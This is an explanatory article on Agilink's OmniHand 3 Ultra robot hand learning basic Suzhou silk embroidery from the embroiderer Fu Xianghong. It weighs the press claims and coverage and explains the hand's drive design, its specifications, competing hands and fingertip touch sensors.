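# Agilink's OmniHand 3 Ultra robot hand and silk embroidery

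## What Agilink showed and who took part

Agilink, a Chinese company that split off from the humanoid-robot manufacturer AgiBot, makes the OmniHand 3 Ultra. It is a dexterous hand, a robot hand with several jointed fingers that can move an object within its grasp. On 30 September 2026 Agilink announced that Fu Xianghong, a master embroiderer in the eastern Chinese city of Suzhou, had taught the hand the basics of Suzhou silk embroidery. A video from the same day shows the hand working with silk, a needle and cloth.

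Agilink sells to factories, warehouses and research laboratories, so embroidery is an unusual subject for it. The appeal is that silk thread and cloth, unlike a bolt, change shape when handled. Thread bends, slackens and slides, and cloth sags or puckers, so a robot cannot simply repeat a movement that worked a moment ago. Engineers call such materials deformable objects, and many ordinary tasks involve them, from folding laundry to fitting cables.

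### The release and the video

The headline of Agilink's English-language press release, *Chinese robot hand learns Suzhou embroidery* (2026), announces both the embroidery and a sales milestone of more than 15,000 dexterous hands shipped. In the opening sentence, Agilink lists four skills that Fu taught: separating silk threads, threading a needle, stretching fabric on an embroidery hoop, and stitching. Agilink calls these techniques "foundational", which is a fairly modest claim. An apprentice who has learned all four can prepare the materials and put in a stitch, but she may still be years away from shading a petal or a bird's wing.

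The story appeared in Chinese about six hours before the English release. The fullest account is Liu Lishan's article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, *机器人“拜师”苏绣！最细的活，最硬的考题* (2026), whose title means roughly "A robot apprentices itself to Suzhou embroidery: the finest work, the hardest exam". Liu reports that Agilink put the video out that morning and that all of it is real footage, with no computer animation. Besides the four skills in the English release, Liu mentions twisting the thread, picking it up with the fingers, and "joint embroidery", in which the hand and the teacher work on the same piece.

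To make finer thread, an embroiderer repeatedly halves a strand of silk, splitting it into two, four, eight and then sixteen parts. According to Liu, the hand made the first two or three splits by itself, then the teacher demonstrated, and she and the robot did the rest together. The work was shared in much the same way in the final scene, where the hand faces a piece of embroidery with the teacher beside it. The video therefore supports the claim that a robot hand took part in embroidering and did some steps alone, but not that it can turn a skein of silk into a finished flower by itself.

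The phrase "real footage" rules out animation, but it does not establish whether a person was steering the hand off camera or how many attempts came before the ones in the video. Liu mentions that Agilink used recordings of human-controlled movement for at least one of the skills, but does not explain how the company controlled the hand during filming.

### Fu Xianghong

Liu refers to the teacher only as an "inheritor" of Suzhou embroidery. Agilink's English release identifies her as Fu and calls her a "master craftswoman" and, in a photo caption, an inheritor. In China, the word can refer to an official title, because governments at several levels name craftspeople representative inheritors of a tradition. Neither Liu nor the caption gives a level for Fu, so it is safer to read "inheritor" as a description than as an official title.

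Her reputation in the craft predates the robot. China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, profiled her two and a half years earlier. *Following the patterns of history* (Deng, 2024) describes her at 59 in a Suzhou studio with large embroideries of flowers, birds and animals on the walls. Much of what she sells is practical, including silk phone bags, clothes, accessories, floor screens and furniture. She also keeps an exhibition hall for the wedding clothes she spent several years making for her daughter and grandchildren.

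Deng calls Fu a master of Su (Suzhou-style) embroidery with a reputation for flower-and-bird pieces. She learned from her family, and the needle was her favourite toy as a child. Fu recalled that almost all the women around her could do needlework in those days, families commonly raised silkworms and worked in household workshops, and many women earned more than their husbands. By 2024 she had a team of about 20 experienced embroiderers, and her daughter had taken up the craft. Deng notes that decades of close work had affected Fu's eyesight and that she stitched more slowly than when she was young.

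Liu quotes nothing from Fu about the robot. In the earlier interview with China Daily, Fu talked about the craft. "For me, Su embroidery is not art confined to museums," she said. She preferred to tie it to everyday life, and was talking about her daughter's embroidered bag, coat and necklace, though the remark may also suggest that she is open to experiments.

### Suzhou embroidery

Suzhou embroidery, *Suxiu* in Chinese, is the silk needlework of the city of Suzhou and the surrounding area in Jiangsu province. The Chinese count it among their four great regional styles, alongside those of Guangdong, Sichuan and Hunan. *Threads of change* (Yang, 2026) gives its age as more than two millennia, while some of the reporting on the robot gives more than 2,500 years, about the traditional age of the city itself. Neither figure comes with evidence.

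Embroiderers use a needle and dyed silk thread on stretched cloth, which is usually silk too. Deng lists the customary subjects as landscapes, calligraphy, flowers, birds and insects, cats, and Buddhist deities. The style stands out because its images can closely resemble paintings or photographs. Embroiderers layer the threads until, in Yang's description, the images reach "near-photographic precision". For centuries they made most pieces to hang in a frame, but that has been changing lately. Yang describes Zhang Xue, a fourth-generation embroiderer who has worked on nearly 100 collaborations with brands and other rights holders and has set embroidery into porcelain tea canisters.

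Silk thread as sold is too thick for the most delicate passages, so the embroiderer splits it lengthwise. Shen Ran (2016), reporting for the China News Service, watched Pu Fengjuan use the tip of an embroidery needle to split one thread into 60 nearly transparent filaments. The thread in Agilink's lesson is split into 16, which is moderate by comparison. Pu lives in Zhenhu, a town on Lake Tai near Suzhou, and began embroidering at eight, when her mother taught her flat stitch. Flat stitch is the most traditional Suzhou stitch and gives a fine, smooth surface. She later took up a looser technique from the 1930s that builds an image from seemingly disordered stitches. Pu compares flat stitch to the meticulous brushwork of traditional Chinese painting and the newer technique to Western oils.

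A learner therefore needs both manual skill and judgment. The manual tasks include splitting silk without snapping it, threading a needle with a nearly weightless strand, keeping the cloth evenly taut and placing each stitch. The learner also has to judge such things as which colour goes next and how thick a strand should be for the edge of a leaf. Deng describes Fu going outdoors to study flowers closely before she stitches them. All four skills in Agilink's release are manual.

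### What later reports added

International coverage began on 6 October with the technology site New Atlas and grew over the next three days. In the New Atlas article, *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, Kardoudi (2026) listed the same four skills and explained that Agilink had asked Fu to train the hand.

On 8 October the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta published Yuri Medvedev's *Китайский робот впервые в мире сделал вышивку тончайшей шелковой нитью* (2026) ("Chinese robot is first in the world to embroider with the finest silk thread"). Medvedev gives no source for the claim that the robot was first. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a robot, since factories have used computer-controlled embroidery machines for decades. It may well be true of jointed fingers holding a needle, but nothing in the article helps to check it. Medvedev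 also writes that the robot passed all its tests, without naming any, and describes the division into 16 strands as the robot's work, leaving out the teacher's share. The article mentions neither Agilink nor Fu.

A day later, Antipov (2026) claimed in the headline of *Силикон, оптика и 300 датчиков*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the hand had closed the main gap in the manufacture of flexible circuits, which are electronic circuits on bendable film. This is a possible use, because handling thin, floppy parts is a real problem on such production lines, but the headline presents it as already achieved. The work that Liu describes in the video involves thread, needles and cloth.

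The most far-reaching claims appeared in Ukraine on the same day. Oleksandr Haidamashko's *Робот навчився вишивати шовком* (24 Kanal, 2026) ran under a headline about robots that can now do what is almost impossible even for people. Haidamashko writes that the craft demands more precision than ordinary people can achieve, and suggests that such systems could work in hospitals, where care during operations is critical. He cites the Estonian newspaper Postimees, and some of his phrasing (AgiBot as a "robotics giant", the 2,500 years) is close to Kardoudi's, so the story had probably been retold at least once before it reached him.

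The claim about human ability is the easiest of these to test, and it is wrong. Shen reports that nearly every household along the lake in Zhenhu has an embroiderer. Fu employs about 20. People learn these skills at home, often as children, though a beginner would make a mess of split silk on the first day and mastery takes many years. Agilink itself claimed that a person had taught the basics to a machine. A fair comparison would be between the hand and a human beginner or Fu, but none of these writers makes one, and neither Medvedev nor Haidamashko quotes Fu.

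### What makes a hand dexterous

Most factory robots hold parts with a gripper, typically two plates or prongs, rather than with fingers. To turn a part over, the robot has to move its whole arm or put the part down and pick it up again. A dexterous hand can move an object with its fingers while still holding it, as a person does when rolling a needle between thumb and forefinger.

How much a hand can do in this way depends in part on its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. A door has one degree of freedom because it can only swing on its hinges. A loose needle has six, since it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. For a robot hand, engineers count the independent movements of the joints. A joint that only bends adds one, and a base knuckle that bends and also sways from side to side adds two. In simpler hands, a single motor may bend two or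 three joints together, so those joints do not count separately. An *active* degree of freedom is an independent movement with its own motor.

Opinions differ on how many degrees of freedom a robot hand needs. Hands on the Chinese market have from 6 to 42, according to China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper that interviewed manufacturers for a supplement on that year's World Robot Conference. One of the interviewees, Zhou Chen, argues that to hold any object and adjust it in all six of its degrees of freedom, a hand needs at least three fingers with three joints each, and at least 12 degrees of freedom. (Three fingers provide 12 if each base knuckle can move sideways as well as bend, which gives each finger four movements.) Zhou puts the human hand at 22 and the number really needed at around 20. On this view, a hand with 6 is strictly speaking not dexterous, and one with 42 has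 more than it can use.

Another interviewee, Lin Tong, objects to treating the number of degrees of freedom as a score. Each added movement adds cost and gives the control software more to coordinate, and past a certain point the hand may fail at its task more often. The interviewees sell robot hands, so their view of the right number may reflect their own products, but the reasoning is sound regardless. Zhidongxi gives the OmniHand 3 Ultra 21 active degrees of freedom, close to Zhou's estimate and one fewer than the human hand. Its fingers can therefore plausibly take the positions embroidery requires, but the number doesn't show whether they can do so accurately and with a light enough touch.

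### Agilink

Agilink's Chinese name, Linjiedian, means "critical point". The company began as the dexterous-hand business of AgiBot, known in China as Zhiyuan. Sources differ by a few weeks on when it was founded. The automotive news service Gasgoo, in *AGILINK, Dexterous Hand Company Spun Off from Zhiyuan, Secures Hundreds of Millions*, dates its official establishment to the end of 2025. Jiang (2026), in *临界点的“成人礼”* for the Chinese business outlet Caijing, described the company on 30 October as just over nine months old, which points to January 2026. A legal registration in December followed by a start of business in January would explain the difference.

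Either way, it is a very young company, but it inherited products and customers. Gasgoo credits it with sales of several thousand hands a quarter in 2025, most of which AgiBot must have made before the split. The chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, told Jiang that many of the core engineers came from large suppliers to the car industry and brought its quality-control methods with them.

In one funding round, Gasgoo reports, Agilink raised hundreds of millions of yuan from an unnamed "top-tier internet giant", Baidu's venture arm and several industrial companies, including the car-parts maker Joyson Electronics. By 24 June, according to Gasgoo's *AGILINK raises nearly 1 billion yuan, with post-money valuation over $1 billion* (2026), the company had completed four rounds in five months. "Post-money" means that the valuation includes the cash the investors have just put in. An undated Gasgoo item,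 *AGILINK Raises Hundreds of Millions*, also says the company's valuation passed $1 billion, but is less precise about the amount raised. It may describe the same round or one shortly before it. Agilink planned to spend the June money on increasing production, collecting data about manipulation, and researching what it calls "Contact Intelligence" models, which a robot that handles silk helps to advertise.

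In June, Gasgoo reported that Agilink had delivered more than 8,000 OmniHand hands and over 10,000 grippers since its founding. The embroidery release of 30 September gives a figure of more than 15,000 hands. Both hand counts come from the company. If they are accurate, Agilink went from delivering about 1,600 hands a month in its first five months to over 2,000 a month during the summer.

A month later, Ziniu News's *灵巧手进厂“打工”了* (2026) gave 15,000 as the number of hands Agilink had *produced*, rather than shipped, during the year as of October, and Jiang uses the figure in the same way. Finished hands may sit in a warehouse, so it would be a little surprising if the two totals matched a month apart. Perhaps the company ships hands almost as soon as it makes them and was rounding down both times. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

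Jiang adds that 15,000 is close to 80 per cent of all the dexterous hands shipped in China in 2025. This compares Agilink's output in 2026 with the whole country's shipments the year before, which would have been about 19,000, so it is not a market share. The 2026 market is presumably larger. Linkerbot, a rival, announced its own 10,000th hand in *10,000 Dexterous Hands Shipped, $150 Million Raised* (2025). It also claimed over 80 per cent of the world market for hands with many degrees of freedom, a category that sellers can define broadly or narrowly.

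The 15,000 figure also covers Agilink's whole range of hands, down to the OmniHand 3 Lite, a rugged model about the size of a computer mouse that Gasgoo describes as suited to small humanoids doing handstands and cartwheels. The total is evidence that Agilink can manufacture in quantity, but it does not show how many of those hands are the model that Fu taught.

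## How the hand moves

### Which OmniHand did the embroidery

At least two different hands share the name OmniHand 3 Ultra. The Ultra-T bends its fingers by pulling on cables, much as forearm muscles pull on the tendons of a human hand. The Ultra-M has its motors at the joints, with no cables in between. The two designs have nearly opposite strengths for holding something as light as silk, so it matters which one Fu taught.

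Agilink's English release refers to the hand only as "a robotic hand". The Russian technology site 3DNews said the company had not named the version, and thought it looked like the Ultra-M, a direct-drive hand shown in Vienna in June 2026.

The best evidence is Liu's launch-day description of the embroidering hand as fully direct drive, with 21 active degrees of freedom. If that is right, the hand was not the Ultra-T. Machine Heart's *The Toughest Dexterous Robotic Hand Yet*, a summary of the Ultra-T's launch, describes that model as tendon-driven, with "22+3" degrees of freedom. The summary dates the launch to 2024, before Agilink existed, while Gasgoo dates it to April 2026. Antipov also describes motors that move the joints without cables, and when he quotes a precision figure for the OmniHand 3 Ultra, he links to Agilink's product page for the Ultra-M.

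The hand was therefore almost certainly the Ultra-M or a close variant of it. Some doubt remains because neither Liu nor Agilink used that name for the hand in the video, and a young company may well revise a product between June and September. Sources also disagree on whether the hand has 20 or 21 active degrees of freedom. Liu and Antipov both give 21, and the figure of 20 may reflect an earlier version or a different way of counting. A difference of one motor would probably not affect whether a hand can handle a needle.

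### How force reaches the fingertip

A robot finger is a short chain of joints, and a motor turns each one, either directly or through a mechanism. The turning effort at a joint, called torque, equals the force at the fingertip multiplied by the fingertip's distance from the joint. On a finger 80 mm long, a pinch of 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water, takes 0.4 newton-metres at the base joint. A lighter touch, say 0.05 newtons, takes only 0.004 newton-metres. For embroidery, the lighter touch is harder to achieve, because whatever connects the motor to the fingertip has to transmit that small torque without losing it.

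In a **direct-drive** hand, the motor sits at the joint, inside the finger or the palm, and the joint turns with it. Strictly, the term also means that there is no gearbox, but hand makers tend to use it more loosely. Small motors spin fast but weakly, so most need gears to bend a finger with useful force. One developer's post, *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*, describes the HX5-D20 as direct drive "rather than tendons or linkages", yet the hand works with the set-up software for Dynamixel servo motors, which normally have gears inside. For Agilink's hand, too, it is safest to take "direct drive" to mean "no tendons".

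The design is attractive because force can travel both ways. A push on the fingertip turns the joint and the motor with it, and the controller can detect the push as a change in the motor's current. Engineers call such a joint backdrivable. American Satellite's *BrainCo Revo 3-21 V-Touch Robot Hand*, a reseller's page for a competing direct-drive hand, presents this as a way to feel objects through the joints without a separate force sensor at each one.

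Friction limits how well this works. If friction in a joint and its gears resists movement with a torque of 0.02 newton-metres, a push at the tip of an 80 mm finger must exceed 0.25 newtons (the torque divided by the finger's length) to move the joint. The motor cannot detect a weaker push, because the joint does not move. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a hand meant for thread also needs touch sensors in its fingertips, however good its motors are.

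Backlash is the slight free play between gear teeth, or between a pin and its hole. When the motor reverses, it turns a little before the joint follows. Half a degree of play at the base of an 80 mm finger lets the tip move about 0.7 mm. This does little harm when a hand squeezes a bolt, because the load keeps the teeth pressed together. It matters more when two fingertips roll a thread, because the fingers keep changing direction and the forces may be too small to hold the teeth in contact.

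In a **tendon drive**, the motors sit in the forearm, wrist or palm. Each motor bends a joint by pulling a cable that runs through guides in the hand and is anchored beyond that joint. A second cable or a spring straightens the finger. The fingers can be slim and light because they carry no motors.

The cable rubs wherever it goes round a bend, and a textbook formula, the capstan equation, gives the loss:

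T(out) = T(in) × e^(−μθ)

T(in) is the tension at the motor's end, T(out) the tension at the finger's end, μ the coefficient of friction and θ the total angle of the bends in radians. With a coefficient of 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, 73 per cent of the motor's pull reaches the finger. Software could easily correct for a constant loss, but this one varies. Friction opposes movement, so when an object pushes the finger back and the cable slides the other way, the tension at the finger can be up to 37 per cent higher than at the motor. The same pull from the motor can therefore produce quite different forces at the fingertip, depending on which way the cable last moved. The angle θ also changes as the finger bends.

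Cable stretch causes a separate error. A cable typically acts on a joint at a radius of several millimetres, while the fingertip is several centimetres away, so a small stretch moves the tip much further. With a radius of 8 mm and a finger of 80 mm, 0.1 mm of stretch moves the tip by 1 mm. Some cable materials also creep, which means they slowly and permanently lengthen under lasting load, so the hand needs recalibrating. Slight elasticity is useful, though, because it lets a finger give way when it hits a table.

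In a linkage design, rigid bars connected by pins replace the cables. A motor, often through a screw, pushes a bar that turns the first joint, and another bar carries the movement to the next joint, so one motor can curl a whole finger. The bars hardly stretch and do not creep, although the pins wear and develop play. The joints cannot move independently, so the fingertip follows one fixed arc as the finger closes. That is fine for gripping a handle, but a fingertip needs more freedom to slide sideways along a thread or change its angle without moving away.

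Designers also combine these methods. *直击WRC2026｜灵巧手新品密集发布，传递出什么信号？*, Jing's (2026) report from that summer's World Robot Conference, describes the Flex 2, a hand in which units in the forearm pull tendons to bend the fingers while motors in the palm move them from side to side. According to Machine Heart, the Ultra-T is also a hybrid, relying mainly on tendons but using direct drive at selected joints, partly to control the fingers' sideways movement better.

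### Size, heat, wear and repair

A direct-drive hand has to fit some 20 motors into about the size of a human hand. Xiang (2026) explains the resulting trade-offs in *WRC 上，我们看到的关于灵巧手的真相*, written for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone after a tour of nearly every hand maker's stand at the conference. Motors take up room, which makes the hand bigger. Smaller motors overheat when they work hard in a confined space, while stronger ones add size and weight again. Xiang concludes that makers of direct-drive hands are really competing on motors.

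Weight matters because the robot's arm has to carry both the hand and whatever it holds. Su Guanlong, who is responsible for products at the hand maker Xynova, made this point to Jing about the 850 g direct-drive Prima 1, and added that tighter packing makes cooling harder. Cooling should be less of a problem in silk embroidery. A motor that holds still against a force turns its electrical power into heat, but the forces in thread work are so small that the motor should need little current.

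Tendons allow the motors, and the heat they produce, to be moved out of the fingers and often out of the hand. Machine Heart gives the Ultra-T's weight as under 500 g, but this may overstate its advantage over direct drive, because a hand's quoted weight may leave out motors in the forearm, which the robot still has to carry. Xiang also reports that some customers do not want a forearm unit because they already have an arm and only need a hand to attach to it.

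Tendon-driven and direct-drive hands are also repaired differently. A worn tendon can disable a finger, so Agilink gave the Ultra-T a quick-release mechanism, and Machine Heart reports that replacing a tendon takes under 10 minutes. On a direct-drive hand, the natural repair is to replace a whole finger with its motors, which the HX5-D20's developers say takes only a few screws. That may be quick, but a new finger presumably costs much more than a cable.

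Neither design lasts very long yet. Agilink's chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, told Jiang in October that both direct-drive and tendon hands survive about 100,000 cycles, while industrial users want anything from somewhat more than that to over a million. At one cycle every five seconds for eight hours a day, a hand would reach 100,000 cycles in about 17 working days, so a factory would be replacing hands every month. That lifespan is long enough for a film about embroidery and for a good deal of research.

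Qiao considers direct drive more precise and steadier to control, and tendons more compliant and better at surviving impacts, but he said that neither is reliable enough for regular factory work. The OmniHand models that Agilink is putting to work in factories use linkages instead. He also said that hands with more than 20 active degrees of freedom are not ready for industry. The embroidering hand has 21, and its drive is also one of the types he considers too unreliable for factories. Jiang describes the company's flagship as mainly a vehicle for exploring the technology. Agilink seems to have chosen the embroidering hand for the film because it is the company's most precise design, not because customers will soon see it on a production line.

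### The Ultra-M's figures

The manufacturer says the Ultra-M weighs 630 g, opens and closes in about 0.3 seconds, has a repeatability of ±0.2 mm, and can hold 3 kg and lift 8 kg. The table compares the first three figures with those for other OmniHand models. The figures for the older hands come from AgiBot's product pages, *OmniHand 2025* and *OmniHand Pro 2025*, and those for the Ultra-T come from Machine Heart.

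| Hand | Drive | Active degrees of freedom | Weight | Time to open or close | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | Direct drive | 20 or 21 | 630 g | about 0.3 s | ±0.2 mm |
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-T | Tendons, some direct drive | "22+3" in total | under 500 g | 0.3 s | – |
| OmniHand 2025 | Linkage | 10 | 500 g | 0.7 s | 0.5 mm |
| OmniHand Pro 2025 | Linkage with screws | 12 | 750 g | 0.8 s | 0.02 mm |

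The weight is moderate for a hand with this many motors. For thread work, a lighter hand helps mainly because the arm can start and stop with less wobble. Any remaining wobble is larger at the needle's point, which sticks out beyond the fingers. Jiang describes a similar effect in one of Agilink's factory trials, where a 1 mm shift in the hand's grip on a power screwdriver moved the tip by 3 to 4 mm.

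Speed is less important than it looks, because no embroiderer needs to open and close her whole hand three times a second. A fast hand can in principle react sooner when a thread starts to slide, but its reaction time also depends on how quickly the sensors and software detect the sliding, which the 0.3-second figure doesn't include.

The load figures are even less useful for judging how the hand would handle silk. A 3 kg load weighs about 29 newtons, hundreds of times the force of the light touch in the earlier example. The smallest force that the fingers can apply steadily would be a more helpful figure. The hand's strength may still help with handling the embroidery frame.

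Repeatability is the most relevant of the four, and the easiest to misread. It measures how closely the hand returns to a position when it receives the same command again, not how accurately it can reach a new place, such as the eye of a needle that has moved slightly since the last attempt. If a single joint at the base of an 80 mm finger produced the whole 0.2 mm error, that joint would have to return to within about 0.14 degrees. Several joints share that allowance, so each has to be more precise. The arm adds its own errors, which the hand's figure presumably excludes. Even 0.2 mm is large compared with the finest silk, so a robot that works with split thread has to correct its position by sight or touch.

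The Ultra-M has about twice as many independent movements as the OmniHand 2025 and closes more than twice as fast. The gain in repeatability is less certain. If AgiBot's 0.5 mm figure for the OmniHand 2025 means plus or minus 0.5 mm, the Ultra-M is two and a half times more repeatable. If it means the full width of the spread, the improvement is slight, from 0.5 mm to 0.4 mm.

AgiBot states a repositioning accuracy of 0.02 mm for the OmniHand Pro 2025, ten times finer than the figure for the Ultra-M. A screw-driven linkage is stiff, which may account for some of the difference. AgiBot may also have measured something else, such as the movement of one finger along its fixed arc with no load. The two figures can't be reliably ranked without knowing the test method.

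The minimum object size listed on the same product pages probably explains better why Agilink needed a new hand for this job. AgiBot lists the smallest object each older model can grasp as 5 mm across for the OmniHand 2025 and 2 mm for the Pro. An embroidery needle is well under a millimetre thick, so by the maker's own figures neither hand could hold one properly. The difference in degrees of freedom matters too. The OmniHand 2025 has 16 joints but only 10 independent movements, and AgiBot lists a single bending angle for each finger, which suggests that one motor curls the whole finger. A hand like that can wave or pick up a cup, but it would struggle to keep a needle still with two fingers while a third draws out a strand.

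The OmniHand 3 Lite, at the cheap end of the range, has very little bearing on needlework. It is 140 mm long and weighs 350 g, according to *AgiBot OmniHand 3 Lite*, a page by the reseller Europa Satellite. Machine Heart puts its price at under $300.

### Rival five-fingered hands

Many hands have specifications similar to the Ultra-M's. Xiang lists five direct-drive hands with 20 to 22 degrees of freedom at the August conference alone. In September Unitree, best known for its walking robots, launched the Dex5-S, a fully direct-drive hand with 22 active degrees of freedom and a starting price of 39,900 yuan (between $5,000 and $6,000), according to TMTPost's *灵巧手不是等AGI才用* (2026). In the same week as the embroidery video, Inspire Robots showed another direct-drive hand with 22 degrees of freedom at a conference in Pittsburgh, according to Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive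 Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026).

The closest match is probably BrainCo's Revo 3, which also has 21 degrees of freedom and direct drive. American Satellite, which sells it for $35,000, lists a pinch force of 20 newtons and a speed of three open-and-close cycles a second. BrainCo chose the design with software in mind. He Xiyujin, a partner at the company, told China Electronics News that backdrivable joints record the path of a movement and the forces of contact at the same time, which makes the recordings more useful for training and makes skills easier to transfer from a simulation to a real hand. The newspaper adds that direct drive gives up some performance. If He Xiyujin is right, the design suits a hand meant to learn a craft from a person, regardless of its mechanical limits.

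Linkerbot takes a broader approach. Its Linker Hand L30 Pro, one of two other hands that New Atlas used as tags on Kardoudi's article about the embroidery, is one of many in its catalogue. Linkerbot says that its hands range from 6 to 42 degrees of freedom and use all the main types of drive. Several product managers told Xiang that the reason for such a range is that no single design suits every customer. FedEx credits Linkerbot's hands with playing the piano and threading a needle in the introduction to *From Demo To Deployment* (2026), an interview with Linkerbot co-founder Su Yang published in July, so threading a needle was not new for a robot hand in September. The silk and the sequence of tasks around the needle are more unusual parts of Agilink's film.

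Some makers of advanced hands don't accept the case for direct drive. Zhou Chen, whose company sells a tendon-driven hand, told China Electronics News that tendons work more like a human hand, cope better with the unexpected, and fit more power into each finger. Zhou Jiaqi, co-founder of another tendon specialist, conceded that tendons are far harder to control but thinks their performance can go much higher. Lin Tong of PaXini prefers linkages because Lin thinks tendons wear out and direct drive lacks force. All three describe real properties of the mechanisms, but each gives most weight to the property that favours the company's own product. For silk, lack of force is the least serious of these complaints, so direct drive looks like a sensible choice.

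### Boston Dynamics and the case for fewer fingers

The other hand in New Atlas's tags belongs to Atlas, the humanoid robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Its designers started from the work the robot would do. Laughing Squid's *How the Gripper ‘Hand’ on the Boston Dynamics Atlas Humanoid Robot* describes a first version with two fingers that was good for light lifting. The engineers then found they needed a third finger to act as a thumb. Boston Dynamics' October 2025 film shows that this thumb can swivel, and heise online's *Three-finger gripper* reports that the hand can do much of what a five-fingered one can.

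The company's reasons are practical. A five-fingered hand is complicated to build and laborious to control, according to heise online, and a gripper on a working robot has to survive rough jobs. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* adds that the engineers optimised theirs for sorting, packing and handling objects, which Atlas would do repeatedly in a factory or warehouse. Karl Price, a mechanical engineer on Atlas, said they also aimed to use as little force as possible while keeping a stable grasp, an aim that an embroiderer holding a needle could share.

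Sales in China support this side of the argument. Several makers told Xiang that the hands they sell most are simple five-fingered ones with linkages and 6 degrees of freedom, followed by three-fingered hands. A technician at the conference asked Jing why a factory should have to use five-fingered hands when three-fingered ones last longer, carry more and cost less. Even Qiao partly agrees. He told Jiang that grippers already do the jobs they are good at, and that dexterous hands are for the 20 to 30 per cent of tasks that grippers cannot do.

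Makers of human-like hands have a reason for the design that applies to any task. PaXini's staff told Jing that recordings of people's hands carry over almost directly to a robot hand with the same shape and movements. For a three-fingered hand with a swivelling thumb, someone has to work out what the fingers should do when a person's ring finger moves. For a company that wants to learn from a master embroiderer, this is a strong argument for five fingers, and perhaps a better one than the needlework itself, because pinching a needle takes only a thumb and one or two fingers. A three-fingered hand that met Zhou Chen's minimum for dexterity might thread a needle well, but it would have fewer fingers free to keep a strand of silk taut at the same time.

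RoboHorizon's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Got New Hands and We Have So Many Questions* (2026) reports that Atlas appeared at the CES technology fair in January with a different, more conventional three-fingered hand, three months after the film about the gripper. Boston Dynamics has since listed a film called "New Hands", with a picture of a robot hand threading a nut onto a bolt, a fingertip task that is closer to needlework than packing boxes is.

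## How the fingertips feel a thread

A five-fingered hand can copy an embroiderer's pinch, but its controller also needs to detect when the thread slips out. Friction in the joints hides very light touches from the motors, so the OmniHand 3 Ultra has a visuotactile sensor in each fingertip, where the silk touches it. Inside each sensor, a small camera records how a soft surface deforms when something presses on it.

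Sources differ slightly on where else the hand has touch sensors. AgiBot (2026), presenting the Ultra-M in July, mentioned only an array in the palm. Liu describes the embroidering hand as having touch sensors from the fingertips over the finger pads to the palm.

### From a dent to a number

A typical visuotactile sensor has an outer pad of clear, rubbery gel with a thin opaque skin. The skin keeps out daylight and gives the camera behind it an even surface to photograph. When a thread presses on the pad, the skin bends into a shallow groove.

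Small lamps inside the fingertip light the skin at a low angle. In the classic design, red, green and blue lamps shine from different sides. The wall of the groove that faces the red lamp looks redder and the opposite wall looks less red, so the colour of each pixel depends on which way that bit of skin slopes. For a matt skin, the brightness that lamp k produces at one pixel is

I(k) = ρ (n · L(k))

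ρ is the share of light the skin reflects, n is the direction the skin faces, and L(k) is the direction and strength of the lamp. Three lamps give three equations, which are enough to solve for ρ and n. In practice, engineers often press a small ball of known size into the pad and record which colour matches each slope.

Software then adds up the slopes from pixel to pixel to produce a relief map of the skin's surface where it touches an object. If the skin slopes by 0.1 (about six degrees) and the pixels are 0.045 mm apart, the surface rises 0.0045 mm from one pixel to the next. A thread appears on the map as a long, narrow trench.

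The software infers force from how the skin deforms in the camera's images. A deeper or wider dent means a greater pressing force, and engineers establish the relation by pressing the pad against a force gauge many times. For sideways force, many sensors have a pattern of dots in or under the skin, and the camera records how far a sideways pull moves them. If the gel were 2 mm thick and had a stiffness typical of soft silicone, a sideways force of 0.005 newtons over a contact patch of 20 square millimetres would shift the dots by about 0.01 mm. That is a fraction of a pixel, but software can track movements smaller than a pixel because each dot covers several pixels.

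The estimate of sideways force is less reliable than the relief map, because pressing on a pad also makes the gel bulge outwards, which moves the dots even when nothing pulls sideways. *被高估的视触觉* ("Overrated visuotactile sensing", 2026), a critical article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, makes this its main scientific objection. The gel deforms in three dimensions but the camera records a flat picture, so different combinations of pressing and sideways force can produce similar pictures, especially when the object touches at several points or along an edge. To address this, some designers mount the pad on springs and use the same camera to measure how far the whole pad moves, which gives a separate reading of the total force.

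In *Beyond Dexterity*, a sponsored article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2026), Agilink says its sensor should let the hand estimate how pressure is distributed, how strong the sideways forces are, how the surface deforms and whether an object is about to slip. The article does not explain the lamps, the gel or the calculation, so the steps above describe the usual method, which may not be Agilink's.

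### From GelSight to the fingertips of 2026

The method comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where in 2009 Micah Kimo Johnson and Edward Adelson pressed objects into clear rubber with a reflective skin and recovered the objects' fine surface relief from photographs. It became known as GelSight. Adelson studied vision, and the first device was closer to a scanner than to a finger. Roboticists later made it smaller and put it on grippers.

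Fitting the camera into a finger was hard because a lens needs some distance to focus. AIhub's *OmniTact* (2020) describes a rounded fingertip containing five cameras made for medical endoscopes, each 1.35 mm wide and 5 mm long. The cameras made most of the fingertip sensitive, including its sides, but the sensor was 30 mm in diameter, far wider than a human finger. According to Huxiu, most current sensors with lenses are more than 10 mm thick. Space is especially tight among the motors of a direct-drive hand.

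*HumanFT* (2024), a paper on a fingertip sensor, mentions two alternatives to cameras. The BioTac infers pressure from electrical measurements, and the uSkin detects the movement of small magnets in a soft layer. Both are compact enough for a robot hand, but cameras are attractive because they can record surface features a few thousandths of a millimetre across. In *A Super-Resolution and Multi-Axis Tactile Sensor with Soft Artificial Skin* (2026), Wei, Lu and colleagues put a soft layer over tiny three-armed springs to measure both sideways and pressing force. In November the chip maker Melexis introduced its first fingertip module, which also measures both, according to AZoSensors' *Melexis Gives Humanoid Robots Sense of Touch with Its First Tactile Fingertip* (2026).

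Huxiu argues that working robots will never rely mainly on cameras for touch. It estimates that a robot would need about 30 camera modules to cover the fingertips, finger pads and palms of two hands. Their cables would not fit through the base of the fingers, and processing 30 video streams would require an external computer drawing more than 100 watts.

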